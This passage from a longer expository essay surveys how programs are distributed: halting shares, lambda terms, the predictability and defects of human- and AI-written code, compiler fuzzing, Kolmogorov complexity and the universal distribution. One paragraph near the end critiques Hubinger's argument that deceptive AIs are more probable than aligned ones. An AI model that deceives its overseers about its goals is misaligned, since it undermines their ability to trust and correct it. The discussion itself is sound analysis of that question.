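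One possible use is to collect evidence for mathematical conjectures. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check the even numbers one by one and halt at the first counterexample, so it runs forever if the conjecture is true. Calude and Stay report that such a program takes 3,484 bits on one natural machine, and that a similar one for the Riemann hypothesis takes 7,780 bits. If either program were still running at the threshold, that would be evidence for its conjecture. But they say the threshold grows exponentially with the program's length, which makes the method hopeless for most interesting conjectures. They add that choosing a machine with a very short program for the conjecture can make the threshold artificially small.

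### Waiting without that assumption

Bienvenu and colleagues draw uniformly from all bit strings of up to n bits and ask which ones halt, without putting any probability on running times. To keep out languages like SpaciousC++, they require the machine to be "optimal". If another machine can produce some output from m bits, an optimal machine can produce it from at most m + c bits, where c depends on the other machine but not on the output. SpaciousC++ is not optimal because converting a program to it doubles the program's length.

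One way to build an optimal machine is to have it read each string as a header that names a language, followed by a program in that language. About one string in a million begins with a given 20-bit header, however long the strings are. Programs in a language that is hard to test therefore never become a negligible share of the total.

On an optimal machine, any given tester fails on a share of programs that stays above some positive number as the program length n grows. That number can differ between testers, but every tester fails on at least a fixed share, the same for all testers, at infinitely many lengths. At other lengths, a well-chosen tester can have a failure share as close to zero as desired.

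Bienvenu and colleagues also prove that the share of programs that halt does not approach a limit as the maximum program length grows. Let H be the number of halting programs of up to n bits. Someone who knew H could run all these programs side by side until H of them had halted, and would then know that the others never will. They could then list the outputs and find a string that none of the programs prints. Since this string can be computed from H, H must itself take about n bits to describe.

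If a formula predicted the share of halting programs to within 2^-d, it would give roughly the first d bits of H, and describing H would take only about n − d more. That is too few if d is large, so the predictions of any computable formula must stay at least some fixed distance from the truth for all large n. But if the share had a limit, a formula whose predictions sweep back and forth between 0 and 1 forever would come arbitrarily close to the truth infinitely often. The share therefore has no limit. It would tend to one if typical programs halted and to zero if they typically ran forever, so neither is true in these languages.

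Self-delimiting machines, on which no program is the beginning of another, aren't optimal in this sense. Calude and Stay show that the share of N-bit strings that halt on them tends to zero as N grows, because a growing share of them begin with a shorter program that halts.

Bienvenu and colleagues then ask how long it takes for almost all the programs that will ever halt to do so. They use the busy beaver function BB(k), the longest running time of any halting program of up to k bits, which grows faster than any computable function. After about BB(k) steps, with a correction to k that is logarithmic in the sizes involved, programs that are still running but will eventually halt make up only 2^-k of all programs. For example, if one runs every program of up to 100 bits for BB(50) steps, 2^50 of those that will eventually halt are still running, give or take a constant factor, or about 1 in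 2^51 of all the programs.

Programs that halt very late are therefore rare even without Calude and Stay's assumption. The assumption matters because it makes the waiting time computable. Without it, no algorithm can compute the waiting time for every k.

### Lambda terms and combinators

The lambda calculus is a small programming language with only variables, functions and the application of one term to another. The function λx.t takes an input x and returns t. Each step of computation replaces (λx.t) u with t, putting u in place of x. For example, (λx.x x) u becomes u u. The term (λx.x x)(λx.x x) therefore becomes itself, so its computation never ends. A term is strongly normalizing if its computation ends regardless of the order of the steps.

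In *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing*, David, Grygiel and colleagues (2009) draw uniformly from the closed terms of a given size. A term is closed if every variable in it belongs to a function in the term, and its size is the number of functions and applications it contains. They prove that the share of strongly normalizing terms tends to one as the size grows, although no algorithm can decide for every term whether it is strongly normalizing.

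David and colleagues get the opposite result for combinatory logic, an equally powerful language without variables. Its terms are built by applying the letters K, S and I to one another, and three rules rewrite them: K u v becomes u, I u becomes u, and S u v w becomes u w (v w). The term S I I (S I I) turns back into itself after three steps. David and colleagues prove that almost every large term contains any given small term, much as a long random text almost certainly contains any given word. Almost every large term therefore contains this loop and isn't strongly normalizing.

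By the theorem, almost every term can run forever if one chooses the steps badly, but some of these terms can still halt if one chooses differently. For example, K S (S I I (S I I)) becomes S in one step if one applies the rule for K first, since that discards the loop S I I (S I I).

In the lambda calculus, any given closed term almost never appears inside a large random one. David and colleagues show that almost every large closed term begins with many λs, each of which binds many variables. Suppose a term begins with a thousand λs. For (λx.x x)(λx.x x) to appear further in, each of its four variables must be bound by the nearest enclosing λ rather than by one of the thousand. If each variable is equally likely to be bound by any of the λs available to it, the chance of this is about one in a trillion, and it shrinks as terms grow and begin with more λs.

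The two results are compatible, even though terms can be translated between the two languages in both directions without changing whether they are strongly normalizing. Combinatory logic has no variables, and encoding them makes terms much larger, so a typical large combinator is not the translation of a typical lambda term of similar size.

Measuring size differently can even reverse the result for lambda terms. *A natural counting of lambda terms* (Bendkowski, Grygiel and colleagues, 2015) represents each variable by the number of λs between it and its own λ. A variable that belongs to the nearest λ adds 1 to the size, one that belongs to the next adds 2, and so on. When terms are counted this way, including those with variables that belong to no λ, the share that are strongly normalizing tends to zero. *Combinatorics of λ-terms* (2016) reaches the same result by showing that almost every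 large term contains any given small one, as in combinatory logic.

When distant variables add more to a term's size, nearby ones become more common, so small loops appear again. Both ways of measuring size are reasonable, so people who agree on the language and on drawing uniformly from terms of a given size can still disagree about whether typical terms terminate.

### Proving that a real program stops

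Hamkins and Miasnikov's tester gives an answer only if the machine halts or its head falls off the tape before it repeats a state. A machine with n states can't run for more than n steps without repeating one. Almost any useful program has a loop, even one that adds two numbers of any length, so it repeats states and the tester gives no answer. The theorem therefore makes the undecidable halting problem easy on a set that includes almost no useful programs.

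We also can't learn much about real software from results that the halting problem stays hard. Valmari considers C++ programs paired with input files. He leaves out programs with comments, because otherwise these would make up almost all long programs and could again determine the result. He proves that every tester fails on at least a fixed positive share of these pairs at infinitely many sizes.

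But his proof guarantees a share of only 1/(2 × 256^(p+1)), where p is the length in characters of a particular program in the proof. If that program were 1,000 characters long, the guaranteed share would be about 1 in 10^2411. The true share may be much larger, but the theorem doesn't show that anyone will ever come across one of these pairs.

Engineers can prove that a particular program terminates because undecidability only rules out a single method that works for all programs. Valmari gives a simple argument that no program is hard for every tester. If a tester fails on some program, one can add a line that recognises this program and gives the right answer. The new tester will still fail on other programs, however many such lines one adds. The argument shows only that a tester with the right line exists. To know what the line should say, someone has to prove whether the program halts.

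The usual way to prove that a loop ends is to find a whole number that gets smaller each time the loop repeats and can't go below zero. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers replaces the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder when a is divided by b, until the second number is 0. Starting from 48 and 18, it goes to 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0. The remainder is always smaller than b, so the second number shrinks every time and the loop has to end. This proves, without running the method, that it halts for every pair of positive whole numbers.

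David and colleagues use the same kind of proof for a large class of lambda terms. They count the λs that bind variables and the λs that bind none. Each step lowers the first count, or leaves it unchanged and lowers the second, so the steps must eventually stop.

Automatic testers can also be useful even if they can't decide every case. Valmari describes testers that answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and are always right when they answer "yes" or "no". If a program returns to an earlier configuration, including everything in memory, the tester can answer "no", because the program will repeat itself forever. On a computer with finite memory, this check settles every case in principle. But a single kilobyte can hold 2^8192 patterns, so in practice one often needs a proof.

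When the tester answers "I don't know", the programmer can change the program. For example, nobody knows whether a short program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture halts. If the programmer limits the search to numbers below a billion, it will certainly halt.

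## How human-written programs differ from random ones

Programmers constantly choose between programs that do nearly the same job, such as when they limit a search so that it is sure to stop. They often make these choices to help other people read the code. Researchers have measured how far the resulting programs are from a random draw, both in their text and in what they compute.

### Predictable text

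In 2012, Hindle and colleagues applied a statistical model designed for English to source code and found that it predicted code even better than it predicted English. In *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017), Allamanis, Barr and colleagues credit them with the first evidence for the "naturalness hypothesis", the idea that software is a form of human communication and has statistical properties similar to those of ordinary language.

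Hindle and colleagues used an n-gram model, which estimates the probability of each token from the few tokens before it. Tokens are words in English, and names, numbers and symbols in code. The model makes its estimates by counting what followed those same few tokens in a large training sample. For instance, after "for (i = 0; i", the next token is very likely to be "<".

If the model gives a token a probability of 1/8, its surprisal is 3 bits, because 2^3 is 8. The average surprisal per token on new text is the cross-entropy, or entropy for short. Raising 2 to that power gives the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would give the same average surprisal.

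*Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that the entropy of Java is around 3 to 4 bits lower than that of English, which suggests that code is 8 to 16 times more predictable. These multiples are 2^3 and 2^4, so they compare perplexities. If predicting the next English word were like choosing among 128 equally likely words, predicting the next Java token would be like choosing among 8 to 16. The multiples don't mean that a language model guesses right 8 to 16 times as often, which would be impossible if it already guessed one English word in five.

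Grammar does not seem to fully explain why code is more predictable than English, even though a programming language allows far fewer kinds of sentence. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, 2018) tested this explanation by removing keywords, operators and punctuation from the code, and grammatical words such as prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions from the English. If grammar were the whole explanation, the gap in predictability should have shrunk, but it grew from about 2–5 bits to about 4–8 bits, depending on the languages and models. Java also remained more predictable than English when the models had the full grammatical structure of both.

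The researchers found similar repetition in legal and technical English and in the writing of people learning English. All of these take effort to write, so people may fall back on familiar phrases when writing is difficult or mistakes have serious consequences. The researchers note that this is consistent with their theory but doesn't prove it.

The 2019 experiment tested programmers' choices more directly. In Java, "i = i + 1" and "i = 1 + i" do the same thing, but most programmers strongly prefer the first. Casalnuovo and colleagues trained a model on about 118 million tokens of Java, then rewrote code from other projects without changing its meaning by swapping the two sides of an expression, adding or removing unnecessary parentheses, or shuffling variable names. The rewritten code was generally less probable under the model than the original. People recruited online also tended to prefer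 the more probable versions.

Even among programs with exactly the same behaviour, programmers keep choosing from a small, familiar subset. A uniform measure over programs misdescribes real code because it gives "i = 1 + i" the same probability as "i = i + 1", which programmers write more often.

Figures for Python in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) can be used to estimate how far human-written code is from tokens drawn uniformly at random. The paper's human-written sample contains 70,542 different tokens. An n-gram model trained on part of the sample has an entropy of 5.06 bits per token on the rest, which is a perplexity of about 33. Drawing tokens uniformly from the same vocabulary would give 16.1 bits per token, or a perplexity of 70,542. Over 100 tokens the difference adds up to about 1,100 bits, so the model gives a typical 100-token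 stretch of human code roughly 10^332 times the probability that uniform drawing does.

Programs drawn from the n-gram model would still rarely do anything useful. The model captures only which tokens tend to follow one another, so its output would look like code for only a few tokens at a time.

### Surprising lines and bugs

In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015), Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues asked whether surprising code is more likely to be wrong. They searched the history of ten Java projects, including the search library Lucene and the database Derby, and found 8,296 sets of changes that fixed bugs. They compared each file before and after a fix to find the lines it removed, which they treated as buggy. They left out changes that removed more than 30 lines.

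Their model combined ordinary n-gram counts with counts from the surrounding code, because programmers repeat themselves locally. Buggy lines had significantly higher entropy than other lines, and fixing the bugs lowered the entropy.

This is useful when someone has time to inspect only a small part of a large program. Starting with the most surprising lines found about as many bugs for the same amount of inspection as following the warnings of PMD and FindBugs, two tools that look for known patterns of error. Sorting the tools' warnings by entropy also made them more useful. But both approaches miss bugs and raise false alarms, and the correlation doesn't show that unfamiliar wording causes bugs. An unusual task may lead programmers both to write unusual lines and to make more mistakes.

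### Code written by language models

Language models now write a growing share of code. They learned to do it by predicting the next token in code that people wrote, so their output might have the same statistics as human code. Improta and colleagues tested this on 787,562 functions in Python, Java and C from more than 34,000 public projects. They gave AI systems the name, parameters and written description of each function, and had them write the rest.

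Improta and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C). All of these are well behind the best systems of 2026. The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones. Improta and colleagues think the models mostly left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks.

Model-written code was not always more predictable than human code. DeepSeek's was the most predictable in every language, at 4.31 bits per token in Python. But GPT-3.5's Python, at 5.26 bits, was slightly less predictable than human Python, at 5.06, and in C, Qwen's code and human code were almost equally predictable. These exceptions came from the choice of names. When the researchers replaced every name and fixed value with a label for its role, human code became the least predictable in all three languages. The remaining gap was small. Human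 Python had 0.95 bits per token, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the AI systems.

Human-written and AI-written code are easier to tell apart when an n-gram model is trained on one and tested on the other. N-gram models trained on AI-written Python had a perplexity of 88 or 89 on human-written Python, compared with about 33 for a model trained on human-written Python. Surprisal also seems to be more even in AI-written code, and *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) describes earlier work that used this evenness to detect such code.

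To compare defects, Improta and colleagues ran standard checking tools on all the code. The table gives the share of functions that got at least one warning, leaving aside those about style, documentation and security:

| Author of the code | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.5% | 34.3% | 45.9% |
| OpenAI model | 38.7% | 35.3% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 69.9% | 49.3% |
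| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.5% | 27.2% | 46.0% |

No author is best or worst in every language, and the kinds of warning differ more between authors than these totals do. In Java written by people, the most common warning is about functions with too many branches. The AI systems often leave parameters unused. In C, the tool reported unused parameters 17,435 times in human code and 87,606 times in DeepSeek's code.

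However, a warning does not always indicate a bug. Almost half of the warnings about human-written Python are for using parts of an object that its author marked as internal, which programmers often do on purpose. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the AI systems, because they had to write each function without seeing the project it came from.

The AI systems' code got more security warnings than people's code in Python and Java. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), an earlier version of the study, had found the same. In C, people's code had more of the serious security warnings. The researchers also tested a newer system, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks, and the tools found defects in about two thirds of its answers. That figure can't be compared with the table, because the researchers picked these tasks from the ones most prone to problems.

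The results for DeepSeek complicate the link between surprising code and bugs, because its Java was the most predictable of all and had by far the most warnings. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which higher-entropy code from language models tended to be less correct, much as Ray and colleagues found for code written by people. Entropy may help to pick out the doubtful parts of one author's code even if it is a poor way to compare authors, since an author who writes the same simple code every time is predictable even when that code is wrong.

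### What long random programs compute

Random programs differ from human-written ones in what they compute as well as in their text. Langdon and Poli studied which functions random programs compute as the programs get longer. In *The Distribution of Reversible Functions is Normal*, Langdon (2003) summarises the finding that, with ordinary instructions, a long random program almost certainly gives the same output whatever the input.

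Ordinary instructions lose information. In the toy language with four instructions, "set to 0" turns all four possible numbers into 0, and "double" turns both 1 and 3 into 2. Once two inputs have led to the same number, no later instruction can separate them. As the program gets longer, more inputs lead to the same number until all of them do, which is why about 99.4 per cent of the toy programs with ten instructions ignore their input.

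A function with n input bits and m output bits has 2^n possible inputs, so there are 2^(m × 2^n) such functions. Only 2^m of them are constant, meaning they give the same output for every input. With six input bits and one output bit, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 functions, but nearly all long random programs compute one of the two constant functions, "always 0" or "always 1".

The theorem assumes that the program can overwrite its input. If the input stays intact, as a file usually does when a program reads it, a later instruction can read it again. Real programs also keep many values in memory and change only a few at a time. The theorem is therefore about a particular kind of machine, as are the theorems about halting.

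Instructions that lose no information lead to a very different limit. An instruction is reversible if its output always determines its input, as with "add 1". Suppose the toy language had only "add 1" and "do nothing". Every program would then add 0, 1, 2 or 3, since adding 4 changes nothing. With three instructions, the shares of these four behaviours are 12.5, 37.5, 37.5 and 12.5 per cent. With ten instructions, they are 25.0, 26.6, 25.0 and 23.4 per cent. Langdon shows that, in general, as reversible programs get longer, every function they can compute becomes equally likely.

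Any particular useful function is extremely rare among random programs. Langdon measured this for the six-multiplexer, a standard test problem with two control bits and four data bits. The control bits determine which data bit the circuit should output, and a correct circuit must give the right output for all 64 possible inputs. If the circuit has at least one spare wire, the chance that a random circuit does this tends to 2^-64, or about 5.4 × 10^-20, as the circuit gets longer, which is the same as the chance of getting all 64 outputs right by tossing a coin for each.

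Short circuits did much better. He drew at least 100 million random circuits of each length, all without spare wires. The problem needs at least five gates, and about 3 in 100 million five-gate circuits solved it. The share peaked at about 10 in 100 million for ten gates and then fell. With spare wires, he found no solutions in more than 10 million attempts.

Evolutionary search found perfect circuits easily. Langdon started with 500 random circuits of 20 gates and six spare wires, favoured those with more correct entries when choosing which to copy, and changed one connection in each copy. All ten runs found a perfect circuit within 30 to 220 generations, so each run tried at most about 110,000 circuits. The search could succeed because it rewarded partial progress, ranking a circuit with 56 correct entries above one with 48.

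Partial credit is not always enough to find a solution. He also tried changing one circuit at a time and keeping only improvements, which solved the same problem in only one run out of ten. The other runs got stuck at circuits that no single change could improve. Solutions were equally rare for both methods, so rarity can't explain why one worked and the other usually didn't.

### Small changes to a working program

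Allamanis and colleagues point out that a small change, such as swapping two function arguments, can drastically change what a program does. If working programs were scattered thinly and at random among all possible programs, nearly every small change to a working program would break it.

Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, measured how often a program still works after a random change. They took 22 programs, including the search tool grep, the compression program bzip2 and four short sorting programs, and randomly copied a piece of code to another place, deleted a piece or swapped two pieces. On average, 36.8 per cent of the changed programs still passed all their tests.

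To avoid inflating this figure, the researchers changed only code that the tests ran, since a change anywhere else would pass automatically. They also counted source code changes that produced identical machine instructions as a single change.

Many changes to a program are harmless for ordinary reasons. For example, quicksort sorts a list by splitting it into two parts and then sorting each part. Swapping the two instructions that sort the parts changes the order of the work, but the sorted list is the same.

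However, a changed program can pass its tests and still behave differently from the original, because a test suite tries only some inputs and checks only some features of the output. When Schulte and colleagues tested a sorting program only for whether it ran without crashing, 84.8 per cent of the changed versions passed. For oggenc, a program that compresses audio, 22.1 per cent of the versions changed at the level of machine instructions passed with one set of tests and 72.3 per cent with another.

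Schulte and colleagues argue that weak tests only partly explain why so many variants pass. For the four sorting programs, the tests ran every instruction, and between 21 and 30 per cent of the variants still passed. They also examined 35 surviving variants of one sorting program by hand and judged that all sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, which the tests ignored, ten changed internal values that didn't affect the result, and six did unnecessary work. So for small programs with good tests, it is reasonable to think that a fifth or more of such changes are harmless. The figures for the larger programs are less certain, because their tests ran only about 38 per cent of the code on average and may have checked even that part loosely.

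These results don't show that working programs are common among all programs. A draw from the neighbourhood of grep starts with grep, which programmers spent years writing and correcting. The copied and swapped pieces also come from grep, so even the random changes use code that people selected. The 36.8 per cent is a share of the programs one step away from a working program, and it is almost no evidence about the share of working programs among all strings of the same length.

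The toy language shows how different the two shares can be. Only 4 of its 64 three-instruction programs compute 2x + 2. One of them is "add 1, do nothing, double". Two of the three ways to swap a pair of its instructions leave its behaviour unchanged, but replacing any one instruction with a different one always changes it. A measure near a working program therefore must specify the kind of change, just as a measure over all programs must specify the language and the lengths.

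Small harmless changes can also add up to a large change. Schulte and colleagues repeatedly changed a short sorting program, keeping only versions that passed the tests, and reached working versions 250 changes away from the original. If 26 per cent of changes are harmless, as in the first round for this program, the chance that 250 untested changes in a row would all be harmless is about 1 in 10^146. With a test after every change, it would take about four attempts per step, or roughly 1,000 in all. The share of harmless changes rose along the way, so the true number of attempts was probably lower.

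Some of these changes even help. In each of 11 programs, the researchers planted a bug that the existing tests missed. They then generated 5,000 variants of each program that passed those tests. For eight of the programs, at least one variant also passed a further test that the buggy program failed. The procedure used no information about the bugs, but it worked because it searched among programs that were already nearly right.

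### Random programs that test compilers

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can run. If it contains a bug, it may silently produce a program that doesn't do what the source code specifies, which programmers call a miscompilation. One way to find such bugs is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds the compiler many randomly generated programs.

The tool Csmith generates random C programs that are valid and whose meaning the language fully defines, whereas a compiler would reject most random strings at once for breaking the language's rules. Csmith compiles each program with several compilers and compares the results, so any disagreement means that at least one compiler is wrong. By November 2013, people had used Csmith to report 481 compiler bugs, about 120 of them miscompilations.

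Another group of tools starts from an existing program and a particular input. The tools delete statements that the program never reaches on that input, which shouldn't change the result. If the result does change, the compiler has made a mistake. These tools have found more than 1,600 bugs by sampling variants of working programs.

Random programs are useful for testing compilers because a compiler should translate every valid program correctly. A single mistranslated program proves that there is a bug, however unlikely anyone is to write it. But some people doubt that bugs found with such artificial code are worth fixing.

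In *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated this for the widely used compiler Clang/LLVM. They selected 45 miscompilation bugs: 27 found by fuzzers, 10 reported by users and 8 revealed by a tool for mathematically verifying parts of the compiler. Developers had already fixed all of them, so the researchers could compare versions of the compiler with and without each bug.

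They then compiled 309 software packages for the Debian operating system, totaling more than 10 million lines of code. For each bug, they checked whether compiling a package triggered it, whether the resulting program differed from the one the corrected compiler produced, and whether the difference made any of the package's tests fail.

Almost half of the bugs found by fuzzing changed at least one package. The changes affected a tiny fraction of the functions and caused only two test runs to fail. The other bugs were triggered less often on average and caused one test failure. Marcozzi and colleagues also examined some of the changed programs by hand and found that the changes either had no effect on what the programs did or would need very specific circumstances to have one.

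So in a mature compiler, bugs found with random programs seem to matter about as little to real software as bugs found in other ways. Both kinds probably matter little because developers and users had already found most of the bugs that ordinary code triggers often. The difference between two failures and one is too small to rank the methods, and the packages' own tests may have missed some errors, as they can with Schulte's variants. The study also didn't cover effects on security or speed. Each of the ten bugs that users reported had affected somebody's real code, even if that code wasn't among the 309 packages.

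## What changes when short programs count for more

Langdon gave all circuits of the same length the same probability, and any particular useful function became extremely rare as the circuits got longer. The length-weighted measure halves a program's weight for each extra bit, so long programs can't outweigh the short ones. An output's probability then depends almost entirely on the length of its shortest program.

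### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x and halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s.

A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a program can print it using only a short loop and the number 1,000,000. Writing that number in self-delimiting form takes about 30 bits, by a formula that Grünwald and Vitányi give. The first million binary digits of pi are nearly as simple, since a short program can calculate them from the same number. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because very few strings have a description much shorter than themselves.

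### Levin's coding theorem

Suppose someone feeds coin flips to a general-purpose machine as its program, and let P(x) be the probability that the machine prints x and halts. The flips produce the shortest program for x with probability 2^-K(x), so P(x) is at least that large. It could be much larger, since many longer programs also print x. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that all of them together add no more than a constant factor:

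2^-K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ C × 2^-K(x),

where C depends on the machine but not on x. Because P(x) and 2^-K(x) are so close in this sense, people use the name "universal distribution" for both.

The theorem holds because an output with many long programs must also have a short one. Suppose one draw in a thousand prints x. At most 1,000 strings can be that probable, so 10 bits can pick x out of a list of them. A program can produce the list by running all programs side by side and, for each string, adding up the weight of the programs that have printed it. So x has a program about 10 bits longer than the one that makes the list. In Levin's proof, the length beyond the bits that pick out x is the same for every x.

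The toy language is too weak for the theorem to apply, but it follows a similar pattern. The table uses the version in which each instruction takes three bits and END takes one:

| Behaviour | Shortest program | Weight of that program | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its input | no instructions (1 bit) | 50% | 57.2% |
| Always 0 | set to 0 (4 bits) | 6.25% | 18.5% |
| Always 1 | set to 0, add 1 (7 bits) | 0.78% | 2.64% |
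| Always 2 | set to 0, add 1, double (10 bits) | 0.098% | 0.97% |
| Always 3 | set to 0, add 1, double, add 1 (13 bits) | 0.012% | 0.14% |

The weights in the third column differ by a factor of 4,096, but the total probability of each of the language's 12 behaviours is only 1.1 to 11.4 times the weight of its shortest program.

The factor may be far larger on a general-purpose machine. In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) puts the constant in the standard proof at well over 100 bits, which allows a factor of more than 2^100, or about 10^30. He criticises researchers who ran small Turing machines, counted how often each short string came up, and used the theorem to convert the counts into complexities. Those complexities were below about 20 bits, so the unknown constant could be much larger than they were. The theorem hardly constrains the odds between two simple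 outputs, though it is informative about very complex ones.

### What an unknown source costs

Let f be any probability distribution over strings that a computer could calculate, and let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that calculates it. If m is the universal distribution, then for every string x,

m(x) ≥ 2^-(K(f) + c) × f(x),

where c depends only on the machine. Mathematicians say that m dominates f. The reason is that the coin flips might happen to spell out the shortest program for f, followed by an efficient code for x based on f's probabilities.

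The universal distribution's surprisal on x exceeds the true source's by at most K(f) + c bits, however long x is. Suppose that a good model of how people write Python takes 100 million bits to describe and has an average surprisal of 5 bits per token. On a corpus of 10 billion tokens, taken as one long string, the model's total surprisal is 50 billion bits. The universal distribution's total is at most 50.1 billion bits plus c, or about 5.01 bits per token if c is comparatively small.

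This holds even if nobody knows f. It covers whatever process writes software, including the programmers, tests and language models involved, provided that a computer could in principle calculate the probabilities of its outputs. A uniform measure offers no such guarantee. If a source always outputs zeros, encoding a million bits of its output takes a million bits under the uniform measure over strings of that length, but only about 30 bits plus a constant under the universal distribution. A preference for short programs is therefore a good starting measure for someone who doesn't know the source but will see a great deal of its output.

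The guarantee is nearly useless when there is little output. For a single Python function of 100 tokens, the model in the example takes 500 bits, while the guarantee allows 100,000,500. Even drawing tokens uniformly from the vocabulary of Improta and colleagues' Python sample would take only about 1,610 bits.

K(f) can also be as large as the complexity of the string being predicted. Grünwald and Vitányi consider a source that always produces the same string x. Its output is certain, but encoding it with the universal distribution still takes K(x) bits. This doesn't violate the bound, because a small addition turns a program for the source into a program for x.

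### Dominance is not resemblance

The two distributions can still differ despite the inequality. The function that adds 3 has probability 1/600 under the length-weighted toy measure, even if a programmer writes it every time.

For any set A of programs, such as those that crash, dominance implies that

f(A) ≤ 2^(K(f) + c) × m(A).

Suppose K(f) + c is 1,000 and only one length-weighted draw in a billion falls in A. The right-hand side is then about 10^292, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. To show that A is unlikely under f, m(A) would have to be well below 2^-1000 (about 10^-301). Describing the people and tools that write real software would surely take far more than 1,000 bits. So even if someone proved that nearly all length-weighted programs crash, or have hostile goals, they couldn't use dominance to conclude anything about the programs people write.

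The choice of machine matters too. Grünwald and Vitányi compare complexities measured in LISP and Java. Any Java program can run in LISP with a translator added, and any LISP program can run in Java the same way. If each translator adds at most 50,000 bits, a string's two complexities differ by at most 50,000 bits. That difference is negligible for a string with a complexity of a billion bits, but it could reverse the order of two strings with complexities of 100 and 200 bits.

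A machine can be designed to favour a particular program. If the first bit of input is 0, the machine prints the source code of a certain word processor and halts. If the first bit is 1, it runs the rest of the input as an ordinary program. All the theorems above hold for this machine, yet at least half of all draws from it produce the word processor's source code.

This is a serious problem for Hubinger's argument that deceptive AIs are more probable than aligned ones. In the example with objectives of 20 and 12 bits, the whole advantage of deception was 8 bits, which a change of language could easily reverse. The argument needs a reason to prefer one language, and the best reason would be that the language matches how networks learn.

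Nobody can fully calculate these measures either. Suppose a program of 100,000 bits could compute K for every string. With a small addition, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K is at least a billion. Specifying "a billion" takes only about 40 bits, so a program of little more than 100,000 bits would print a string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction.

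One can approximate K(x) from above by running all sufficiently short programs side by side and noting the shortest that has printed x so far. This estimate eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has. A file compressor also gives an upper estimate. Vitányi considers this estimate reasonable for natural data, assuming that such data don't contain hidden mathematical patterns, like the digits of pi, that a compressor would miss.

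### When average inputs are as bad as the worst

The weighting also changes what "average" means when a program gets random inputs. One simple version of quicksort splits a list around its first item. For a million items in random order, it makes about 28 million comparisons on average. If the list is already sorted, it makes about 500 billion, because every split leaves one side empty.

A uniform draw over orderings will almost never produce the sorted list, so that slow case hardly affects the average. But "already in order" is a very short description, so a simplicity-weighted draw would produce the sorted list more often. If it did so one time in 1,000, that case would add 500 million comparisons to the average, about 18 times as many as the randomly ordered lists add.

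Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved that, for every algorithm, if inputs of each size are drawn from the universal distribution, the average running time is at least a fixed fraction of the worst running time. The worst input of a given size has a short description, because a program can find it by running the algorithm on every input of that size and picking the slowest. If this description takes c bits once the size is known, the worst input has a probability of roughly 2^-c or more, so the average running time is at least about 2^-c times the worst. The number c includes the length of the algorithm, but it doesn't grow with the size of the input.

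A similar argument works for errors. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, consider fast algorithms for yes-or-no questions that some slower method can always answer correctly. If the probability that such an algorithm errs on n-bit inputs, weighted by the universal distribution, is at most 1/n³, then it errs on only finitely many inputs. The first n-bit input it gets wrong can be described using only the two methods and the number n, so that input has a probability of at least 1/(n (log n)²), up to a constant factor. For large n, this exceeds the 1/n³ allowed for all errors combined.

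Under a uniform draw, an algorithm can satisfy the same limit and still make many mistakes. For 100-bit inputs, the limit is one in a million, which allows about 10^24 wrong answers.

In this respect the universal distribution seems closer to ordinary use, since people often give sorting programs lists that are already sorted. It also keeps hard cases from dropping out of the average merely because most inputs are patternless. But the constants are again a problem, because if describing an algorithm takes 10,000 bits, the theorem guarantees only that its average time is at least about 2^-10,000 of its worst-case time. That bound gives no practical reason to expect a slow run.

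### No free lunch

Everitt and colleagues study methods that search for the highest value of an unknown function on a finite set of points. Each method picks one point at a time, sees the value there, and never picks the same point twice. Under the uniform measure over functions, each unseen value is equally likely to be any of the possible values, whatever the method has already seen. The values it finds are therefore independent, uniform draws, no matter how it chooses the points.

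David Wolpert and William Macready proved this "no free lunch" theorem in 1997. Everitt and colleagues point out that it implies a method that climbs uphill finds the top no sooner on average than one that deliberately goes downhill. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint later showed that the theorem holds if and only if any two functions that have the same values, but at rearranged points, are equally probable.

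The universal distribution violates this condition. Some functions are 0 everywhere except at one point, where they are 1. If that point is the first in the list, the function has a short description that doesn't get longer as the list grows. But with a million points, at least one position for the 1 takes about 19 bits or more to describe, because there are too few shorter programs to cover every position. On a large enough set, the first function is therefore more probable than one with its 1 in such a position. Everitt and colleagues conclude that some search methods do better than others, and that looking in simple places first can help.

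They also prove that the gain is limited. A function that is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else is a needle in a haystack, since finding a 0 gives no hint about where the 1 is. If all positions are equally likely, every method needs (n + 1)/2 evaluations on average for n points, or about 500,000 for a million points. These functions are all simple, because describing one only requires the position of its 1. By dominance, the universal distribution includes the uniform distribution over these functions with some fixed weight. If that weight were 1/1,000, any method would need at least about 500 evaluations on average for a million points, and the number would grow in proportion to n.

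Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating this, because the constant may be tiny. One of their bounds has a constant of about 2^-100 for a search method that takes 100 bits to describe, so the search space would need more than 10^30 points before the bound required even one evaluation.

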